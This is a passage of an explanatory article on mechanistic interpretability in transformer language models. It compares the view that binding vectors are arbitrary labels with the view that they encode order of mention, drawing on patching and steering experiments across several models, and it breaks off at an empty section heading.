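# Binding vectors and other regions of transformer embedding spaces that lack a consistent meaning

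## Vectors, directions and the problem of binding

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) and revise those vectors in steps until they yield a prediction of the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent. They have had much success treating concepts as fixed directions in the space of vectors, such as one direction for the gender of a noun and another for the sentiment of a film review. This approach doesn't work for some parts of the space. A well-studied example is the binding vector, which a model adds to its representations of an entity and an attribute, marking them as a pair. The vector that links Alice to France in one passage can link a square to the colour green in the next, so what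 it refers to can't be determined without the passage.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process as a running sum. At each token position, the vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. "Embedding space" here means the space these vectors lie in, from the first lookup to the last layer. An activation is the value that the residual stream, or some other internal vector,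 takes on a particular input. Elhage and colleagues believe that the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens, and binding depends on this.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position $i$:

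$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

An attention head chooses where to read from by how well a query matches each key, and its value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves. If a head at the end of a question is to draw on one earlier word rather than another, the vectors at those two words have to differ in a way that changes how well their keys match the query.

A direction is a line through embedding space, and a subspace is a flat region that several such lines span. A single head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other. If we set aside layer normalization, a rescaling step, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it doesn't change the model's behavior. So nothing in the basic design gives any individual coordinate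 a meaning of its own, though training might still do so.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts are directions is older than transformers. In earlier word embeddings the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands close to "queen", as if the space had a gender direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when each feature, roughly a property of the input, has its own direction and the directions of all the features present add up. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

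$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. As long as the $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$ gives back roughly $a_i$. Anyone who knows the direction can read off the concept.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so an active feature also produces weak readings along the directions of several others. In experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a small network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, the network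 represented more of them, along directions that were not all perpendicular, because rare features are seldom active at the same time. A weak reading along a direction may therefore be interference rather than a sign that the corresponding feature is present.

Researchers disagree about how much of a real model works this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (every feature is a direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions can approximate some of the features that people can interpret. The weak version is hard to refute, because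 a defender can always reply that a feature that failed was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset behind every such claim.

### Reading and editing activations

Most of the experimental work uses three tools. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. The choice of property matters a good deal. Lee and colleagues recount that on a model of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

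Patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match the text the activation came from. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) copies activations from a sentence about a linguist into the same sentence about an actor, then checks which of the two the model names.

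A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. The dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet contained a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its strength steered the model's text towards the bridge.

### The binding problem

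Suppose a text mentions a green square and a blue circle. If a model represented the scene as the sum of the concepts in it, it would compute

$$v_{\text{green}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

A blue square with a green circle gives the same four concept vectors as a green square with a blue circle. Since addition ignores order, the sums are also the same. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. To distinguish such cases, the representation needs something besides the concept vectors to record which concepts belong together.

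A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token instead of adding everything into a single sum, but this does not solve the binding problem by itself. To answer "What colour is the square?", an attention head has to draw on "green" and ignore "blue", and it can't choose between them if their vectors encode only the colours. Closeness in the text would settle this example, but not a text that lists all the shapes first and all the colours afterwards. What the model learned in training is not enough either. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model's weights can supply Paris and Bangkok, but only the passage pairs Paris with Alice, so the activations have to encode the pairing.

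The crudest solution is to give each combination its own direction, such as one for green squares and another for blue squares. With $m$ concepts there are up to $m^2$ pairs, so a thousand concepts could require a million directions. The vector for "green square" would also have no systematic relation to the one for "green circle". Zhang and McCoy consider the number of combinations far too large for natural language, where many different words can fill each place in a sentence.

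Psychologists met the problem first. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register colours and shapes separately and in parallel across the visual field, and that focused attention is the "glue" that joins them into objects. In their first experiment, people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, and search time rose in a straight line with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested about 60 milliseconds per item. When the target was anything blue or any S, each extra letter cost about 3 milliseconds. Without attention, on this theory, features float free and can recombine wrongly, so that a person reports a colour from one object on the shape of another. How human binding works is still open, according to *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*. (Attention in a transformer shares the name, and the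 analogy should not carry much weight.)

The same difficulty then became a weapon in the argument over whether neural networks could explain thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, held that classical theories of mind build mental states out of symbols with a combinatorial structure, and that connectionist theories, those based on neural networks, have no commitment to any such structure. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a method for building the structure out of vectors. Take a filler vector $f$ (the content) and a role vector $r$ (the place it occupies), multiply every number in one by every number in the other, and add up the resulting tables:

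$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}$$

A tiny case shows why this works. Treat colours as fillers and shapes as roles, and let green and square each be $(1,0)$ and blue and circle each be $(0,1)$. The two scenes are then

$$\text{green square, blue circle: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{blue square, green circle: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two scenes have different tables. Multiplying either table by the vector for "square" returns the colour of the square, which is green in the first scene and blue in the second. This step is called unbinding, and it works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. If they are not perpendicular, the multiplication uses slightly altered versions of them.

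The drawback is size, since binding two vectors of $n$ numbers takes a table of $n^2$ numbers. Zhang and McCoy keep the table small in their patching tests by using 128 numbers for a filler and 4 for a role. A learned linear map then turns the resulting 512 numbers into a vector as long as an ordinary activation. For a fixed set of roles, this is equivalent to giving each role its own matrix and adding the results, $Ax + By$. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss this scheme, which resembles what attention layers do. Zhang and McCoy fitted such a formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations at the full stop in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), and for more than 90% in three models built to produce one vector per text. Patches computed from the formula had almost the same effects as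 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the activations have a richer structure than a bag of concepts, at least for sentences from one template with hand-chosen roles.

Those roles, subject and object, mean the same thing in every sentence, but Smolensky's formula doesn't require this. A role could instead be a tag with no meaning of its own, attached to both a colour and the shape that goes with it. Wattenberg and Viégas compare such tags to the identifiers that link records in a database. They point out that the tags could be effectively random, as long as different ones are far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

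### Three ways to lack a consistent meaning

A tag of that kind works like a cloakroom ticket. The number 12 always serves to match a coat to its owner, but it refers to a different coat each day. A region of embedding space that holds such tags lacks a consistent meaning in the sense that what it refers to changes with each passage.

An interpretation of a direction may also hold for one kind of text and fail for another. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also note that two studies of "gender" in language models measured different things, one the step from "king" to "queen" and the other gender bias in sentences about nurses. Results like these show that an interpretation can fail to carry over to new texts. It would take further evidence to show that the same direction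 has some other definite meaning there.

A region may also never have described the text. Wattenberg and Viégas divide features into those that represent the input, those used in intermediate processing and those that prepare the output. They suspect that people often try to interpret the last two kinds as if they represented the input. A direction might hold a partial result that only a later layer can use. It might also have no effect because no later layer uses it, even though a probe could still find a pattern there.

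Researchers disagree about where each of these descriptions applies, and binding vectors are the test case with the most experiments. Feng and Steinhardt propose that binding vectors are arbitrary labels that only show which items belong together. A rival view is that they encode order of mention, so that a given vector means "first" or "second" in any passage. A third view is that order of mention is one of several signals that the model combines to recover a pair.

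## The view that binding vectors are arbitrary labels

The case for arbitrary labels rests mainly on experiments by Feng and Steinhardt on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models. On their account, the binding vector that a model adds to both an entity and its attribute is a label unrelated to the words themselves. When a question names the entity, the model finds the attribute with the matching label. In the passage about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, "Alice" and "France" would carry one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" another.

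### The mechanism

Number the pairs in a passage 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let $Z_E$ be the activation at an entity $e$ and $Z_A$ the activation at an attribute $a$. If both belong to pair $k$, the proposal is that

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ are the lexical components, which encode the words themselves, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding vectors. An entity's binding vector need not equal its attribute's. The model only has to match $b_E(0)$ with $b_A(0)$ rather than $b_A(1)$. Feng and Steinhardt edit a token at every layer at once, so each symbol stands for a stack of vectors, one per layer.

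The formula would be wrong if the label on a country depended on the country or on who lives there. A model could build a vector at "France" that means "France, where Alice lives", with no separate label that would work equally well for Thailand. The experiments test whether the label is as independent of the country and its resident as the formula requires.

### Moving activations between passages

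Most of the experiments use passages like the one about Alice and Bob, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. Unless noted otherwise, the model is LLaMA-30b.

To test whether an activation holds only a word and a label, Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on two passages with different names and countries and patched activations from one into the other. Suppose Alice's passage is patched from one that begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The researchers replace the activation at "France" in Alice's passage with the one at "Italy" and leave her passage's other activations unchanged. The model should now place Alice in Rome if the copied activation holds Italy plus the label for pair 0, whereas a record that Italy goes with Carol would be useless in a passage without her.

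The results matched the second prediction. When asked about the person in the edited pair, the model answered with the new country, and its answers about the other person stayed the same. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the model answered questions about the new name with the new country, but gave roughly equal probabilities to all the options when asked about the old name. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability.

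A copied activation has the same position as the one it replaces, so the model might still have found it by its position in the text. This is easy to check in LLaMA and Pythia, which don't add position information to the residual stream. Instead, their attention heads rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position before comparing them. Changing the rotation changes a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt used this to swap the positions of the two names in steps, and then did the same with the countries.

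If the model relied on position, its answers should have switched. Swapping the names made almost no difference. Swapping the countries made the one that moved later in the text a slightly more likely answer, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias towards recent text. They correct for it by subtracting each country's median log probability across the questions, and their accuracy figures include the correction. This seems fair, since the correction doesn't use the right answers and so can't create a pairing that the model lacks.

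They also argue, informally, that a model with both properties must use something like their mechanism. Factorizability means that an activation behaves as if it contained only a word and a pair number. If moving the tokens also changes nothing, the model must be matching pairs by those numbers. But this argument doesn't establish what the number encodes. The researchers moved tokens only after the model had computed their activations, so a record in an activation that its word was mentioned first would have survived the move.

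### Exchanging the labels

Nobody can observe a binding vector directly, because it only ever occurs as part of a sum. Averaging gets around this. Over many passages with randomly chosen countries, the average lexical component is the same for pair 0 as for pair 1, so it cancels when we subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}[Z_{A_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Z_{A_0}] = \big(\bar{f}_A + b_A(1)\big) - \big(\bar{f}_A + b_A(0)\big) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

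The same calculation on the names gives $\Delta_E$. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples for each estimate, then added $\Delta_A$ to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second. If the formula holds, this swaps the labels without changing the countries, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the names should have the same effect, and swapping both sets should restore the original answers.

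| Labels exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| On the countries, with random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| On the names, with random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| On both, with random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy here is the share of answers that match the pairing in the text. An edit that only damaged the model's memory of the passage would lower accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing between two countries. Accuracy fell to almost zero, which means the model consistently gave the other person's city. The recovery when both sets of labels are swapped is equally strong evidence against damage, since two damaging edits would be unlikely to repair each other. The random vectors had the same length as the estimated ones but different directions,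 so the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not its size.

The model can also reason from the edited pairing. In a harder version of the task, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, that the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. LLaMA-65b, a larger model, answered correctly 73% to 79% of the time. Exchanging one set of labels cut its accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71% and 77%. Feng and Steinhardt also tried passages that link a name, a country and a hobby, with questions that give any two and ask for the third. Exchanging one set of labels reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less in every arrangement.

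### Which label a pair gets makes little difference

The averaging method yields only differences between labels. This is a limit of the formula itself and more data would not help. Take any fixed vector $c$, subtract it from every lexical component and add it to every binding vector:

$$\big(f_A(a) - c\big) + \big(b_A(k) + c\big) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The activations haven't changed, so we can't use them to determine which split is right. There is a fact about how $b_A(0)$ differs from $b_A(1)$, but not about what $b_A(0)$ is on its own.

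A small example shows why a model might not need anything more. Suppose that the binding subspace has two dimensions and that the model matches each person to the country with the nearest label. Let Alice and France have the label $(1,0)$, and Bob and Thailand $(0,1)$. The squared distance from Alice's label to France's is 0, and to Thailand's it is

$$(1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2$$

so the model picks France for Alice. Now add $(5,3)$ to all four labels. Alice and France move to $(6,3)$, and Bob and Thailand to $(5,4)$. The distances are still 0 and 2, and every answer stays the same, although no label is anywhere near its old value. Exchanging the labels on the two countries, by contrast, puts Thailand at $(6,3)$ and France at $(5,4)$, and the model now picks Thailand for Alice.

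Attention heads, however, compare vectors by dot product, and some shifts change which dot product is largest. If a head used the shifted labels directly as queries and keys, Bob's score would be $5 \times 6 + 4 \times 3 = 42$ for France and $5 \times 5 + 4 \times 4 = 41$ for Thailand, so the head would attend more to the wrong country. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a real model still matches people to the right countries after such shifts.

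Feng and Steinhardt ran an experiment on LLaMA-13b. They began with two pairs and subtracted the estimated difference between their labels from the second pair's label, so that both pairs had the same label. Accuracy dropped to chance. They then gave the pairs new labels from a plane defined by the differences between the three labels in passages with three pairs. They fixed one pair's label and moved the other's across a grid. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two labels were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even at points well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. The pattern was the same for several choices of the fixed label. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that certain attention heads compare the labels, which would explain why distance matters.

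The labels are therefore arbitrary only within a specific subspace, which is where the model reads them. A random direction has no effect because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to that subspace. Within the part of the subspace that the researchers explored, any two well-separated points can serve as labels. A researcher who has found the subspace can say what it is for, but can tell who lives in France only by comparing the label on "France" with the labels on the names.

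A model does not pick labels at random. The averaging method works only because pair 1 gets roughly the same vector in every passage. If a model drew fresh labels each time, the difference between the averages for pair 0 and pair 1 would be close to zero. Wattenberg and Viégas are right that random labels would serve the purpose, but the labels LLaMA assigns follow a pattern, which in these passages coincides with order of mention. For this reason, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes Feng and Steinhardt's results as evidence of a positional mechanism, and it points out that the results cover only passages with two or three pairs.

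### The same labels in other tasks

If labels are independent of what they label, the ones from a passage about colours should work in a passage about countries. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on passages with three people and three countries. They first subtracted the differences between the labels, which reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, and then added differences estimated from another task.

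| Source of the labels | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
| Names before countries | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name with a description of the person's career | 0.47 |
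| No labels | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.33. The result for coloured shapes is the most striking, since those passages contain no people or places and the colour plays the role that the name plays elsewhere. The passages that list all the names before any of the countries also matter, because they separate each name from its country, so a label can't simply mean "part of the same clause".

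The method did much worse on biographies, though still better than chance. Each biography is usually a whole sentence, and the method edits attributes as if they were single words. Feng and Steinhardt had not expected it to work on attributes that long.

Exchanging labels had the expected effect on most tasks and worked better in larger models of both families. Feng and Steinhardt report the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they studied. They take this as a counterexample to the common belief that larger models are harder to interpret. However, all the transfers match the first pair in one task with the first pair in another, and the second with the second. The results therefore show that the labels don't depend on the subject matter, but don't rule out that the labels carry information about order.

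### Identifiers and pointers

Besides database identifiers, Wattenberg and Viégas discuss another way in which programmers connect pieces of data, the pointer. A pointer is the address of a location in memory. A transformer could use one by storing, in the vector at one token, the position of another. If $p_j$ stands for position $j$ and $A_r$ is a matrix for the relation in question, the vector $t_i$ at token $i$ becomes

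$$t_i + A_r\, p_j$$

With a shared identifier, such as a customer number on an order and an invoice, neither record contains the other's location, and a program connects them by finding equal values. In a transformer, a matrix $A_{\mathrm{id}}$ would pick out the part of each vector that holds the identifier, and tokens $i$ and $j$ would belong together when

$$A_{\mathrm{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\mathrm{id}}\, t_j$$

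If the vector at "France" held the position of "Alice", moving "Alice" would leave it pointing at the wrong token, whereas a shared identifier would still match. Feng and Steinhardt's position test made this kind of change, and the answers stayed the same. This is evidence against pointers to token positions in their tasks, though other models and tasks may differ. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues (2024) in which certain attention heads seemed to pass position information much as pointers would.

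A single pointer has definite content because it refers to a place in the text, but an identifier is informative only when another vector matches it. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore warn that a sparse autoencoder, which processes one activation at a time, might find no useful signal in a subspace full of identifiers.

### Evidence from other kinds of model

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, looked for similar labels by repeating all three tests on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image shows two solid objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and the model is asked what the sphere contains. To answer, it has to connect a region of the image to a letter in the text, and the only link between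 them is a colour word.

Saravanan and colleagues estimated the differences between labels from a separate set of shapes, colours and letters. Swapping the labels on either the two objects in the image or the two letters cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 or less. Swapping both pairs restored it to at least 0.95, and random vectors had no effect. Swapping the labels on the colour words made no difference. They had predicted this, because the question concerns only the object and the letter, which still share a label. In another test, they replaced the image activations of one object with those of an object of a different colour. The model assigned the new object the old one's letter, even though its colour no longer matched the text.

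This is good evidence that a label can connect an image to a text, but weaker evidence that the label is arbitrary. The two objects always occupied the same two places in the image, so the label could encode the place. Other work on such models makes this more likely. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes location in the image as the index that ties an object's features together. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces spatial binding to representations of order, which come mostly from the part of the model that processes the image. A location can label any object because it doesn't depend on which object occupies it, but it still has a meaning.

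In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked when labels develop. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in ever-new pairings, so a network could not rely on memorizing which attribute usually goes with which entity. They used half of the entities to estimate the difference between the two labels at the final token, then swapped the labels in sequences with entities from the other half. The answer switched to the other attribute every time.

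The labels depended on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the exchange switched the answer in 23% of cases. When each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, it did so in 44%. The exchange had its full effect even in a network without attention layers, though Li and Webb say it is an open question how such a network implements the mechanism. Their results suggest that networks learn content-free labels when the words give little help, which fits the idea that labels are a general solution to the binding problem and not specific to LLaMA. But each label in this task also indicates whether the entity came in the first or second pair, so the experiment can't distinguish an arbitrary label from a record of order.

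A model also has to distinguish what is true from what someone believes, imagines or remembers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested three models of about three billion parameters each on passages in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They trained a small subspace so that patching only the part of an activation inside it would change which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on hypothetical situations also worked for beliefs, past events and other kinds of context. The average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the kind of context used in training.

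The parallel with binding vectors is partial. As in Feng and Steinhardt's work, a small part of the space has the same function for many different contents, and its effect adds to that of the entity's identity. However, Steele and colleagues say explicitly that they have found something other than entity binding. Differences of means work very well for binding vectors, but here they did no better than a random direction. Each produced the alternative colour in about 58% of cases, compared with 100% for a trained four-dimensional subspace. Related contexts, such as "yesterday" and "in the past", also had similar representations, so the points in this subspace carry some meaning.

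Their companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), uses a text where Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. It identifies a subspace at the colour words that controlled the answer. When trained on questions about Anna's belief, this subspace controlled answers about reality nearly as well. A separate subspace at the end of the question selected between belief and reality. This second subspace also differs from a binding vector, which is present on both members of a pair before the question arrives. These experiments therefore support a reusable subspace for keeping track of context, and add little to the case for arbitrary labels.

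### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception themselves. They had tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt listed each option with a letter before giving the review, so the model had to connect letters to options before it reached the review. In one prompt C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and in another the letters were swapped.

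Copying activations between the two prompts, at the last fragment of each option and the space after it, switched the model's answers almost completely to the other prompt's letters. Under the label account, copying the activation for "Negative" should have changed nothing, because "Negative" came first in both prompts and its activation should have contained the word plus the label for pair 0 in each. The activation at the option evidently contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. They don't explain why the model uses it here, and until someone does, researchers can't assume that a new task will involve labels.

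A network trained on simple programs also seems to store the name of an item's partner. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8" and "q = b". The network had to give the value of the variable in the last line, and that variable could be up to four steps away from a number. It gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of new programs.

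At the right-hand side of a line, the researchers found one subspace that encoded the number and another that encoded the variable's name. Patching the number's subspace changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and patching the variable's subspace did so in 87%. This confirms that a transformer can learn to keep a value and its address in separate parts of the same vector without special machinery. The scheme is closer to direct binding than to an abstract label, because the subspace encodes the letter itself. The letter b works as an identifier that can refer to 8 in one program and 3 in the next, but "this is b" has the same meaning in every program.

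Early in training, the network learned to answer with the number on the first line, which helped raise its accuracy from 12% to 56%. Wu and colleagues found that the finished network still used this shortcut whenever the answer was on that line, and followed the chain of variables only when the shortcut would fail.

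## The view that binding vectors encode order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt's labels coincided with the order in which items were mentioned. Other researchers conclude from this that a binding vector encodes an ordering index, a number for an item's place in that order.

### An ordering direction

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, searched for such a record in lists of seven boxes. One of their texts lists coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and the contents of four more boxes, then ends with the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence over 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations were ordered along the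 leading direction by the box's place in the list, and boxes in the same place clustered together whatever their letters.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the activation of the first box along it:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $x$ is the activation at "Z", $B$ gives its coordinates along the two leading directions, $v$ is one step along the ordering direction, and $\beta$ is the number of steps. $B^{\top}$ converts the result back to a full-length vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Although the letter was still Z and the text still put the coffee in Box Z, Llama2-7B completed the sentence with "stone" instead of "coffee" after one step and with "map" after two.

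Three steps should have produced the fourth item, a coat, but the model gave "map" again. Four, five and six steps produced the fifth, sixth and seventh items, as predicted. Dai and colleagues explain the error by saying that each place in the list covers a stretch of the direction instead of a single point. Steps of a fixed length can therefore land in the same stretch twice or skip one.

They repeated the experiment with five other templates, in which people sell, apply, move, bring or push things. After three steps the fourth item was the most common answer. The paper also includes 18 worked examples from Llama2-7B, with six edits each. In 88 of these 108 edits (81%) the model gave the predicted item, and in the other 20 it gave the item just before or after it. These examples may not be typical, but if the edits had merely damaged the activation, the wrong answers would probably have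 been scattered over the whole list.

The edits had similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a fine-tuned model called Float-7B. The researchers chose the step length separately for each model, for example 2.5 for Llama2-7B and 0.65 for Llama3-8B. So the places lie in order along the direction at fairly even intervals, but the size of the interval differs between models.

The direction might encode a token's position in the text rather than its place in the list. To test this, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every box to a later position. The value along the ordering direction correlated strongly with the ordering index and almost not at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a long run of "ah" after the first pair. Moving one step along the direction still favoured the second item, whereas it would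 have pointed to an "ah" if a step meant "a few tokens further on".

In another control, which bears more directly on binding, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the things and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The first thing and the first box still had similar values along the direction, and the overall correlation was only slightly weaker. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, not whether two items are related. If that is right, the model numbers items whether or not they belong together, and binding comes from how it uses the numbers later.

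All of these edits changed activations in the unfinished sentence. They show how the model uses a question to select an item, but not what it stored at "coffee" or "Z" when it first read the list.

### The lookback mechanism

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) had already found that models keep track of entities using the position of the correct one. Roughly the same circuit (a set of cooperating components) did this before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models performed better mainly because they handled the position information better.

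Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the model's whole computation from passage to answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person did not fill it.

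They call the model's method a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, here an ordering index. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside some content, the payload, and the other, the pointer, sits at a later token that may need that content. An attention head takes its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and if the two match, it copies the payload to the later token. This is useful because the question comes after the story, so the model can store contents with addresses and later fetch the ones the question requires.

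For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and "bottle" encode "first character" and "first object". Those at "Carla" and "cup" encode "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" holds copies of the indices for Carla and the cup, which form the address. The payload is the index of the coffee itself, "second state". (A state here is what a container holds.)
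3. By layer 34, the last token of the prompt holds copies of the indices for the character and object in the question. They match the address at "coffee", so attention brings "second state" to the last token.
4. That index now serves as a pointer. Between layers 52 and 56 it matches the same index at "coffee", and attention brings forward the word itself.

The best evidence for this account comes from patching the last token. Prakash and colleagues took a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. They wrote another story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last token from the new story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer",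 which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. This is what we should expect if the copied activation encoded the drink's position in the order of mention but not the drink itself.

They tested the stored indices by exchanging the two sentences about Bob and Carla. This changes whether "beer" is the first or second drink mentioned, but not who owns it. Copying the activations at both drinks from one version to the other made the model name the wrong drink, most reliably when the copying was done in layers 33 to 38. This experiment goes beyond that of Dai and colleagues because it edits what the model stored while processing the story.

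In another test, the researchers swapped the indices at the characters and objects. When they let the model recompute its activations at the drinks, the answer stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together. When they held those activations fixed, the answer switched. Feng and Steinhardt saw the same pattern: the answer stayed the same when they swapped the labels on both members of each pair, and switched when they swapped the labels on only one.

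The experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Qwen also used the mechanism with three characters, objects and drinks. But *Mixing Mechanisms* describes these settings as narrow, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) cites evidence that order becomes a noisy signal in the middle of long lists.

Models may also use references that are not ordering indices. When a story includes a sentence about Bob being able to observe Carla's actions, Prakash and colleagues find a separate marker on that sentence. A further lookback uses this marker to retrieve information about Carla, so the model can add what she did to what Bob believes. They suspect that the payload is Carla's ordering index but could not establish this with only two characters.

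*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) directly examines the queries and keys that have to match. It measures how they vary together when a box has the same place in the order as the item in the question and when it has a different place. Comparing the two isolates a subspace for order, which the paper treats separately from the one for the words themselves. Order also appears in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, so it is a large part of what they encode in this task.

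### A grid for several facts about one entity

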